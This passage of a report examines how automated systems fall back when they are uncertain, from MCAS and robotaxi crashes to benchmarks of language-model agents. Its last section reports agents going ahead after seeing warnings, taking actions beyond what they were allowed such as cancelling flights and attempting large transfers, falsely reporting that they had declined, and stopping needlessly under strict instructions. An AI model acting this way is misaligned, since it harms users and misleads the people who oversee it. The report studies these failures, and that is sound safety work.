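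Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise and counter such a fault within about four seconds, much as Uber had relied on its operator. But according to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. Pilots were also poorly equipped to recognise the fault, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual and a software error had disabled the sensor-disagreement alert on aircraft without an optional display.

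The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the redesign.

| Change | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| The flight computers compare both sensors, and disable MCAS for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much | One faulty sensor could set off MCAS |
| MCAS activates once each time the angle becomes high | MCAS kept returning after the pilots had corrected it |
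| MCAS can never move the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot control the nose with the column alone | Repeated activations added up to more force than the pilots could hold |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors works on every aircraft | Crews did not know that a sensor had failed |

Boeing set the permitted disagreement between the sensors at 5.5 degrees. They differed by far more than that on both fatal flights, so comparing them would probably have been enough to prevent the crashes. The limit of one activation and the cap protect against faults that the comparison misses, such as two sensors that are wrong in the same way.

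The comparison gives MCAS a simple way to detect a doubtful signal, which it lacked before, and MCAS now does nothing when it detects one. That is a good default because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency tested it that way and found it stable. Doing nothing was not safe for Uber's car, because it meant continuing towards a pedestrian at more than 40 mph.

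### Making a doubtful action less dangerous

Corroboration, the practice of acting only when separate sources agree, reduces false alarms but increases missed dangers. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases and misses 5% of real dangers, and that their errors are independent. A system that acts only when both sensors detect danger would give a false alarm in 0.01% of harmless cases and miss 9.75% of real dangers.

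| The system acts when | False alarms | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor detects a danger | 1% | 5% |
| Two sensors both detect it | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Either of two sensors detects it | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| At least two of three sensors detect it | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Requiring two sensors to agree suits MCAS, because a missed activation does little harm. In emergency braking, the same rule nearly doubles the number of missed dangers, which is a serious drawback. A third sensor reduces both false and missed activations, and European regulators pressed Boeing to add a third source of angle-of-attack data to the MAX for a similar reason.

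These figures are too optimistic if the sensors can fail together. In 2008, water froze inside two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A320 near Perpignan in France. Both stuck at almost the same value, so they agreed with each other and the aircraft's stall protection did not work. The crew then tested that protection at low altitude, and all seven people on board died. A radar and a camera make a better pair than two identical sensors because they tend to fail for different reasons.

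Waiting to see whether a signal persists filters out brief errors, such as a reflection that lasts for one radar scan, but the vehicle keeps moving during the wait. Uber's car travelled about 19 metres during its one-second pause, and it needed about 21 metres to stop at the limit of its tyres. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by measuring persistence from the moment something first appears in the road, without waiting to identify it. Herzberg had been visible to the sensors for 4.4 seconds when Uber's software started its pause, so the signal had already persisted for long enough. Waiting also gives no protection against a stuck sensor, like the one on the Lion Air flight.

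A system can also start gently and use more force as the evidence improves. Light braking does little harm if it is wrong, so its evidence threshold can be lower than that for an emergency stop. It also gives the sensors and the driver more time. In most of Volvo's simulations, slowing down gave Herzberg time to walk clear, so the car did not have to stop. However, a car that slows for every shadow will annoy its driver and may surprise the one behind.

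Limiting a system's authority means capping the total effect it can have, however certain it appears to be. The cap has to cover repeated actions, which MCAS's original 2.5-degree limit did not. It should also leave the system enough authority to do its job. Uber's limits kept needless braking mild but left the software unable to respond to a real emergency.

Finally, a person needs to be able to override a mistaken action quickly and without losing other controls they need. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled this for MCAS. To stop MCAS for good, pilots had to use a pair of switches that also cut off their own electric trim. The Ethiopian crew used them, and then could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air at high speed. When they switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

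FMVSS 127 bars carmakers from fitting a switch whose only purpose is to disable AEB, with an exception for law enforcement, because a driver annoyed by one false alarm might leave the system off for years. A brief override, such as pressing hard on the accelerator, stops the unwanted braking but leaves AEB on for the next emergency. This requires someone at the controls, which a driverless taxi may not have. In San Francisco, a Cruise taxi made a crash worse by what it did after it had stopped.

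## Choosing the fallback: stop, pull over, ask or hand back control

A driverless taxi that cannot continue its trip can stop where it is, pull over, or ask a remote employee what to do. It has no driver to take over, but other vehicles and aircraft can hand control back to a person on board. Each of these fallbacks has made an emergency worse, even though all of them seem cautious.

### What a minimal risk condition is

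The car industry takes its vocabulary from *J3016* (2021), a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. It defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the automated system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3 of the standard's scale, the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. Robotaxi companies describe their cars as Level 4.

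The standard allows different kinds of stop. A car may stop in its current path, leave the active lane first, or drive back to its depot. *Minimal risk condition*, a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, explains that the right choice depends on where the vehicle is and what has gone wrong. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might steer to the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow shuttle in a town centre might stop at once if its forward laser sensor (lidar) is damaged.

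Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, is only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It need not be the least risky option, and J3016, which defines the term, is explicitly not a safety standard. A car stopped across a tram line can meet this definition even though a tram could hit it.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that just pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3. He also reports that the term may change to "mitigated risk condition", which he regrets.

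### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing an intersection in San Francisco. A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian who had stopped in the crosswalk, knocking her into the robotaxi's path. Koopman reconstructed what followed from two partly redacted reports that Cruise had commissioned.

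| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead. Braking now would have avoided her |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands steering and braking |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
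| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip switches the car to a degraded mode, which slows it down |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. The first stop lasted a twentieth of a second, so no remote employee could have prevented the second movement. The car might have gone on for up to 100 feet if her body hadn't been making a wheel slip, which caused it to stop early.

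Cruise designed the car to pull out of the traffic lane after many collisions and stay put after others. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose its response based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Clearing the lane is sensible when another car has scraped a door. In this case, the software misidentified the type of collision and pulled over when it should have stayed put.

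A gate that triggers on low confidence might not have helped, because the software had produced a definite classification. But there were other signs of trouble. The software had lost track of a pedestrian who had been a few feet away, and it had braked for an unidentified object in the road in case it was a person. Braking was an improvement on Uber's software in Tempe, which did not brake for an object it could not classify. Cruise's car then drove on, though no one had established what it had hit.

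Koopman recommends that after any collision the car wait briefly for remote staff, and not move until the software has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone under the car. The rule for weighing harms from earlier in this report supports this. Suppose dragging a trapped person is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for one minute. Moving immediately is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 100,000. Software that has just hit an unidentified object can hardly establish that the chance is that low. The wait can also be short, as remote staff at Cruise were on the line within five seconds.

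Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. It estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, testers would need to drive 30 million miles without such a collision to show that the rate was below one in 10 million miles. Because road tests will rarely produce these events, engineers have to reason in advance about how the car should respond.

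A car that stays still also leaves an injured person waiting, so someone has to call for help. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors contacted the emergency services. A bystander called them. Rescuers arrived about eight minutes after the crash and had to ask the remote staff to keep the car where it was.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been so quick to clear the lane because San Francisco had complained loudly about the company's stranded cars, which had blocked traffic and fire crews. Two years later, another company's cars stopped and stayed put, causing the kind of trouble the city had worried about.

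### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic signals out across the city. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, explains that the company's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. However, a car "may occasionally request a confirmation check" from staff before it proceeds, a precaution Waymo introduced in its early days.

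Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation spiked, a backlog formed, and cars sat in the road waiting for answers. According to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), Waymo trains its cars to call for guidance at a dead signal, which sounds more routine than "occasionally".

The fullest figures are in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Waymo had disclosed that 829 of its cars were operating in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. They had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, or about two per car. In 96% of these, the car eventually drove on without being fetched. The other 4% were as many as 64 stoppages.

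The 96% is less reassuring than it looks, because a car that blocks a street for half an hour and then drives away counts towards it. Waymo claims confidentiality for the durations and locations, so the city could not tell how long most stoppages lasted. It did record three cases in which Waymo cars hindered the fire department:

- At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to let more crews in.
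- A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- Another car blocked a street near a working fire. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait to reach Waymo. They called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

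SFMTA cautions that the effects of the stranded robotaxis are hard to separate from those of the blackout, and that the large majority of that day's emergency calls had nothing to do with the cars. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The true number was probably higher because busy staff did not log everything. The evidence shows that the cars got in the way of particular crews and buses, but not how much they slowed the city's emergency response overall.

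Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and directed the cars to park and return to depots in waves. Most of the reports to the city came after that, between 6 and 8 p.m. Removing hundreds of cars from gridlocked streets takes much longer than halting passenger service.

### How the queue built up

A confirmation check is a cheap precaution when few cars need one. Suppose that ten remote employees answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they clear 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, a car rarely waits long. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute:

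- After 8 minutes, 40 cars are waiting, and a new request takes two minutes to reach an employee.
- After 30 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them waits 150 / 20 = 7.5 minutes.
- If requests then fall back to 15 a minute, the staff need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest rise in demand can turn short waits into long ones. Real queues may grow faster, because a waiting car blocks others, which then need help too.

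Ordinary operation gives little warning that a fleet has too few remote operators. Suppose 800 cars each have a 1% chance of asking for help in any given minute, independently of one another. They make 8 requests a minute on average, and the total exceeds 20 in fewer than one minute in 10,000. Ten operators who can together handle 20 requests a minute would seem to be more than enough. But a blackout gives every car the same problem at once. If it raises each car's chance of asking to 3%, the average becomes 24 requests a minute and the queue starts to grow. Tests on individual cars will not reveal this shortage, because requests that were independent in testing come together in an emergency.

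Before Waymo explained what had happened, Smith suggested several possible causes. The power cut could have disabled wireless networks, so remote staff may have been unable to reach the cars. (Axios reports that it did knock out cellular networks.) The cars may have rejected the staff's suggestions as unsafe, or Waymo may have had a poor system for sorting requests. Waymo's account suggests that the cause was the queue of requests, although the other problems could have added to it.

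Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking each other. When that happens, the order in which employees answer the cars matters as much as how fast they answer. With ten employees, one becomes free every three seconds on average. If the system could identify a car in the path of an ambulance and put it first, that car would hardly wait, even with 149 others in the queue.

More staff would also help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. At a city hearing in March, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but would not give numbers. A California law gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

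### When a car should stop asking

Waymo's cars already had a good default for when their requests went unanswered, which was to treat dark intersections as four-way stops, but during the blackout they waited in the road. Waymo later began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross these intersections "more decisively".

Whether this is an improvement depends on which mistakes the checks were preventing. Suppose a check prevents a mistake at one crossing in 1,000, and the mistake would do as much harm as blocking the road for 3,000 minutes. The check is worth blocking the road for up to three minutes. A car should ask if the answer would take 30 seconds, and go ahead on its own if it would take 7.5 minutes. The threshold for asking should rise with the length of the queue, which the car's software can access.

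A blackout also makes the streets more dangerous, which could justify waiting for a check. If mistakes became common enough that checks prevented one per 300 crossings, a check would be worth a ten-minute wait. Waymo told the city that its cars had crossed the 7,000 dark intersections without incident. By the rule of three, that supports an incident rate below about 1 in 2,300, which favors going ahead. But staff had approved some of those crossings, so the record is weaker evidence about cars deciding alone.

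A remote assistant can also give a wrong answer. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, when a robotaxi reached a stopped school bus with its red lights on. The remote assistant had to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The robotaxi then passed the bus illegally, and Koopman classes the incident as triggered by the assistant. Three human drivers also passed the bus.

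### Cars that kept going

Waymo's biggest problems in 2026 were the opposite, with cars continuing where they should have stopped or turned away. Six times in April, its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

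Waymo stopped driving on freeways, updated the software to slow down when it detects a possible construction zone, and resumed on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Another Waymo car tried to overtake the California Highway Patrol during a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Most drivers who have never seen a traffic break would guess that they should stay behind the police.

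California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo said those incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it was still working on a remedy. The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car had been obeying an officer until something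 temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for this problem by 6 November.

The evidence doesn't support blaming these incidents on the more decisive behaviour that Waymo introduced after the blackout. That update concerned dark signals, and most of these incidents happened on freeways. Waymo's explanation of the spring incidents does not involve the update, and neither do California's stated reasons for the ban.

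A compromise between stopping and continuing can also fail. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road. Slowing is a good response when the next few seconds will resolve the uncertainty, but in this case the water was still there when the car reached it.

Designers need to choose the condition for leaving a fallback state as carefully as the condition for entering it, because a correct stop can end too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier fault in which Waymo cars stopped for a school bus but set off again before the bus had switched off its flashing lights. Cruise's car had also stopped and then moved too soon.

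Suspending freeway driving is also a fallback, and Waymo applied it to its whole fleet. J3016 uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a system is built for. Taking freeways out of that domain means no car has to recognise a closed lane at 65 mph. Passengers lose some time on slower roads, but the measure needs no judgement from the car.

### Handing control back

In a Level 3 car, the fallback is the person in the driver's seat, who takes over when the car alerts them. The J3016 standard calls this alert a request to intervene. In one of its examples, a radar sensor fails, and the car alerts the person and keeps driving at a lower speed for several seconds while they take over. The person doesn't have to watch the road before the alert. The standard compares their readiness to that of someone who notices a telephone ringing without having listened for it.

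The risk in handing back control is that drivers take much longer to understand the situation than to hear the alert. At 60 mph, a car travels about 270 metres in ten seconds. A driver who looks up from a film has to find the hazard, work out what the car has stopped doing, and steer, all within the time the designers allowed.

Pilots have more training and usually more time, but a handover can still go badly. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, causing faulty readings for about a minute. Because the readings were inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without the normal protection against stalling. French investigators found that the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and that the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit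 the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The autopilot on Air France flight 447, like Boeing's redesigned MCAS, switched itself off when its sensors disagreed. But MCAS works only while the pilots are flying by hand, whereas the autopilot had been flying the plane. When it disconnected, a startled crew had to fly by hand, a difficult task that they had rarely practised at high altitude. Holding the same attitude and engine power would probably have kept the plane flying until the sensors cleared. A system can often prepare for a handover by keeping the machine steady and showing the person which information has become unreliable.

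A robotaxi with no driver aboard may still hand control to a person, such as a firefighter. According to SFMTA, San Francisco firefighters who find a driverless car in their way try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If the remote staff cannot move the car, the company may release it to the firefighters, who drive it away. The city recorded at least four cases of first responders moving cars this way during the blackout, while Waymo knew of two. Firefighters are poor fallback drivers because they are most likely to meet a stalled car when they are already on their way to an emergency.

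### Matching the fallback to the situation

Designers can compare fallbacks by estimating how long the machine can remain in each one before it does serious harm, and how long help would take to arrive in bad conditions. If help would take longer, the fallback is only a first step, and the designers have to add another fallback that works without help.

After the Cruise crash, a stationary car would have done little further harm for several minutes, and remote staff needed only seconds to connect. In the blackout, a car in an ambulance's path began doing harm almost immediately, while help could take 40 minutes. An airliner cannot stop in flight, so it needs fail-operational equipment or a crew who can fly it.

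The table applies this to some common cases. The last column gives a response the car can carry out without a network connection or an available employee.

| Situation | First response | If no help comes |
|---|---|---|
| Minor sensor fault on a freeway | Pull onto the shoulder and stop | Stay there with the hazard lights on |
| Collision with something unidentified | Stay still and call the emergency services | Stay still until someone at the scene has looked under the car |
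| Dark traffic signal | Treat it as a four-way stop, and ask only if the junction is confusing | Cross slowly when it is clear, or turn away and park out of traffic |
| Possible lane closure or police roadblock | Slow down and stay behind the cones or the police | Leave by the nearest open lane or exit, at low speed |
| Emergency vehicle behind a stopped car | Move aside | Move aside anyway, unless there has been a collision |

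The rows can conflict. For example, a car that has just hit someone may also be blocking the ambulance coming for them. The car should stay put, because the crew can walk the last few metres and a trapped person cannot get out of the way. Designers have to set such priorities in advance. Waymo's construction-zone incidents show what can happen when the software ranks two hazards wrongly.

A fallback may also depend on things that fail in the same emergency. A car can't pull over when gridlock blocks the kerb, and it can't get remote help without a phone network and someone with time to answer. Engineers can test for this by cutting the connection to a group of cars at once and watching where they end up, first in simulation and then on a closed course. San Francisco has asked the state to require robotaxi companies to provide emergency plans and, if the city requests it, to take part in joint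 exercises. City officials also want their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software so that fewer cars reach the emergency, but Waymo would not commit to that at the March hearing.

The same comparison applies to the water plant. If the detector disconnects a controller at night, the pump may run safely for an hour before a tank overflows, while an engineer may need two hours to get there. The plant should still alert the engineer, but it also needs a fallback that works within the hour, such as a float switch that cuts the pump when the tank is full, without relying on the network or the engineer.

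## Software agents: why they act when they have reason to stop

Software agents can usually stop more safely than cars or airliners. A stopped car can block an ambulance, and an airliner cannot stop in flight, but an agent that has not yet deleted a file or sent a payment can wait for an answer, which usually causes only a delay. The rule of thumb that a system should stop when its confidence is low should therefore suit software agents well. But in researchers' tests, the agents that people now use for office work and programming often carry on even after reading a clear reason to stop.

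A language-model agent uses tools in a loop. The model writes a request, such as "read this file" or "cancel this booking", other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next request until it declares the task finished. A chatbot that misjudges which of two flight bookings its user meant gives the user a wrong answer they can ignore, but an agent that makes the same mistake can cancel the wrong flight, and nobody may notice until the traveller reaches the airport.

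### Tasks in pairs

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed test so far of whether agents stop when they should. The test runs in 42 simulated systems, such as a travel-booking service and a bank, with 541 tools in total. Lookup tools read information, verify tools check whether a step is allowed, and commit tools change something.

The test has 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should finish the job. The other task differs in one respect, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, and the agent should decline or ask the user. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25%.

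About half the tasks require the agent to change something. To pass the "stop" version of these, it must not use the critical commit tools and must tell the user it has stopped. The rest require only a report, so another language model judges the reply.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one that the model should finish and one that it should stop. On average, models got both right in 45.7% of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 was within the margin of error of that score. Models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have finished, but on only 59.1% of those they should have stopped. If the two abilities were unrelated, a model with those averages would pass about 0.806 × 0.591 = 48% of the pairs. The actual average was close to that, so being able to do a task evidently did not help a model notice when it should stop.

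Some reasons to stop were much harder to act on than others.

| Reason to stop | Example | Average share of pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| A tool is missing or broken | The tool that verifies a traveller returns an error | 61% |
| The consequences are out of proportion | A request to send $5,000,000 from a personal account | 46% |
| Information is missing, ambiguous or conflicting | A file's metadata gives the year as 2024, and the official registry has 2025 | 40% |
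| The instructions contradict each other | A request for records "both marked resolved and not marked resolved" | 33% |

The models were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved commit tools and 61.8% of those that asked only for a report. The cost formulas earlier in this report require stronger evidence for a harmful action than for a harmless one, and nothing in these results suggests that the models applied such a rule.

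Each model ran each task once, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. There is no human baseline, and three reviewers thought that between 2% and 6% of a sample of the tasks were badly designed. Scores also depend on the software that connects the model to its tools. Kimi K2.5 scored 12 points higher when it was moved to different software.

All 17 models were available by May 2026, so newer ones may do better, but the trend within model families was mixed. The stronger Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than the smaller ones, by 13 and 22 points respectively, whereas the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at finishing tasks but worse at stopping.

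### Cancelling first and checking later

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel her flight and rebook her in a window seat on the next departure. A careful agent would book the new seat before cancelling the old flight. If there were no window seat, it would ask her what to do while she still had a ticket. In simulated systems, Liu and colleagues saw leading models cancel first, find no suitable seat and then report that the rebooking had failed.

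Even a high confidence score would not justify cancelling a flight before checking whether the next one has a window seat. Suppose the lookup adds 1 unit of delay, being stranded is as bad as 500 units, and the next flight has no window seat one time in 20. The expected loss is then 25 units if the agent cancels first and 1 unit if it looks first. An agent that is 95% sure of finding a seat would pass many confidence thresholds, but it would need to be more than 99.8% sure to justify skipping the lookup.

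One of the paired tasks was a harder version of this request, in which the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The agent could read the contradiction before changing anything, but seven models cancelled the flight before mentioning the problem.

Liu and colleagues sorted all the runs in which an agent should have stopped into four outcomes:

- In 59.9%, the agent stopped and told the user.
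- In 17.8%, it took no critical action but gave no sign that anything was wrong, so the user might assume the job was done.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead without objecting.
- In 2.6%, or 115 runs, it acted and then told the user that it had declined.

The last outcome is rare but especially dangerous, because the user has no reason to repair the damage. Its frequency also varied by model, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 produced it in roughly one in ten of the runs that involved commit tools.

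In 97 of the pairs, the reason to stop appears only partway through, in a tool's output. These pairs can show whether agents miss warnings or disregard them. In 27.6% of those runs, the agent saw the warning and went ahead, in 8.6% it never came across the warning, and in 1.2% it acted before the warning appeared. So 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the warning. In one case, GPT-5.4 stated that a file was confidential and under embargo, said it would do an "internal-style brief analysis", and then gave the user the protected content.

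Some of the safe outcomes were due to luck. Three models tried to send the $5,000,000 in the table's example, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account held $4,825.33.

### Figures that make an answer look possible

An agent may also have to stop because nobody could know the answer. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin toss over so short a period. Aggarwal chose 40 cases from after the models' training, and the price had risen in half of them. Each model could give a probability, search the web, which could not return anything from the future, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any answer with a probability as a commitment.

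| What the model saw | Commitments |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The question and two past prices | 14.8% |
| The question and a full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel, but for a different asset | 3.5% |

The panel barely changed the probabilities. Their average distance from 50% rose from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points, so a typical answer was still near 42% or 58%. The result is therefore milder than the 54.0% suggests, since a client who hears "about 55%" is not far from the truth. If an answer counts only when it is at least 15 points from 50%, the commitment rate with the full panel drops to 7.5%. The answers still scored slightly worse than saying 50% every time, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.250.

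An agent's decision to answer may trigger the next step, such as placing a trade. A gate outside the model that required at least 65% confidence in one direction would have blocked most of these answers, while a developer who relied on the model to decline would have let them through.

In a separate experiment on 24 market events, Aggarwal tested whether the information in the panel affected how often models committed. With a short panel of prices and two indicators, the 12 models committed 24.5% of the time. A full panel of real figures raised this to 37.6%. When Aggarwal replaced six indicators with the same asset's values from an earlier date, the rate was 38.3%, and when every figure was false it was 36.8%. The models had no way to detect the substitution, so relying on those figures was not itself an error, but the question was unanswerable even with real figures.

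The effect varied widely between models, and three Claude models produced nearly all of it. Claude Sonnet 5 committed 4.2% of the time with the short panel, 62.5% with the real one and 70.8% with the six false indicators. Two OpenAI models and Google's Gemma committed almost every time, whichever panel they saw. Four models never committed, although one, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly produced output that the scoring software couldn't read. The remaining two models responded weakly.

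A model's rate of committing on one set of questions was also a poor predictor of its rate on another. Claude Opus 4.8 committed on 12.5% of the market events with a real panel but on 86.1% of a different set about cryptocurrency, sport and weather. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 45.8% of the first set and none of the second.

Of those three subjects, weather showed the largest rise, from 9.1% without data to 55.7% with a full panel, but it is the weakest evidence. Aggarwal asked whether it would rain ten days ahead and gave the models a rain probability from a real type of forecast, which has some skill at that range. A model that was given "24%" and answered 24% may have been right to do so, and there were no recorded outcomes to check against. The cryptocurrency questions did have outcomes, and their rate rose from 9.4% to 34.7%.

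The models could tell the two kinds of question apart when the answer was on the screen. Aggarwal paired the same panels with questions such as "is the 14-day RSI above 42.6?" (the RSI is a market indicator). In 864 attempts, the models never declined to answer and were right 99.9% of the time.

### Making the model judge first

Since the models seemed able to recognise an unpredictable question, Aggarwal told them to classify the question before choosing what to do. On the share-price questions with a full panel, this one-paragraph instruction cut commitments from 54.0% to 10.2%, with no measurable loss on answerable questions. Models classified the question as inherently unpredictable 90% of the time, and after doing so they committed in only 4 of 910 cases. An instruction of the same length to "be thorough and diligent" cut the rate only to 47.6%, so the improvement came from asking about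 knowability rather than from the extra words.

A similar check worked on business advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models pointed this out in at least 91.7% of responses when asked for academic scrutiny of the figures, but in at most 18.3% when asked for practical advice about them. A follow-up message asking them to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored the caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

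That message reveals what is wrong with the answer, which a real user may not know. All six of Okumura's scenarios also concerned companies adopting AI, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. But both studies support having the model decide whether the evidence is good enough in a separate step, before the step where it has to be helpful.

Aggarwal also trained a small model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, to make this judgement without a reminder. The training set had 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable ones came with an impressive but useless panel, paired with cases in which the panel did settle the question. The trained model committed on none of the 40 share-price cases at any level of evidence and still answered all the answerable questions. (With only 40 cases, the true rate could be as high as 9%.)

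Aggarwal tested whether the model had learned to decline any question about the future. The test used answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and unanswerable questions about the present, such as what a covered die shows. The model declined all 54 unanswerable questions and none of the 48 answerable ones.

The training stopped working reliably when the required reply had no space for reasoning. When the format asked only for a decision and a probability, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%, depending on the training run. On the unpredictable questions, some runs called the web search instead of declining, which is harmless but pointless. One run of a variant with 24 fewer training cases committed to an answer on all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions and gave a probability for each.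 Many agents must reply in rigid formats that other software can read, so a developer would need to test the trained model in the exact format it will use. Aggarwal trained only one small model, and a larger one might behave differently.

### Permission to quit, and quitting too often

A simpler remedy is to tell an agent that it may give up. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested this and found that it made agents substantially safer and only slightly less helpful. Most agents showed what the paper calls a "compulsion to act", which they overcame only when given specific instructions. The paper also acknowledges that quitting is a crude response when the agent could resolve the problem by asking the user a question.

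Whether an agent can stop safely depends on how far it has got through a task. An agent changing a traveller's flight can stop without harm before it cancels the original booking, but if it stops after cancelling and before rebooking, the traveller has no ticket. Developers can reduce this risk by grouping linked actions so that the agent either completes the whole group or undoes the steps it has taken.

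Liu and colleagues measured how often models stop unnecessarily when told to be careful. They instructed three models to check that each request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask for clarification if it was not. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks on which a model stopped when it should have gone ahead.

| Model | Instruction | Stopped when it should | Pairs passed | Stopped needlessly |
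|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 44.0% | 40.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strict | 75.1% | 62.9% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 43.0% | 36.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strict | 67.0% | 58.2% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 79.0% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict | 92.9% | 51.2% | 40.7% |

The instruction helped the two models that had rarely stopped and made Claude Opus 4.7 worse overall. Liu and colleagues wrote it knowing the eight types of problem in their test, so a developer who doesn't know what will go wrong should expect a smaller gain. A milder instruction that only permitted the model to ask or decline raised Gemini's score to 55.6% and DeepSeek's to 47.8%.

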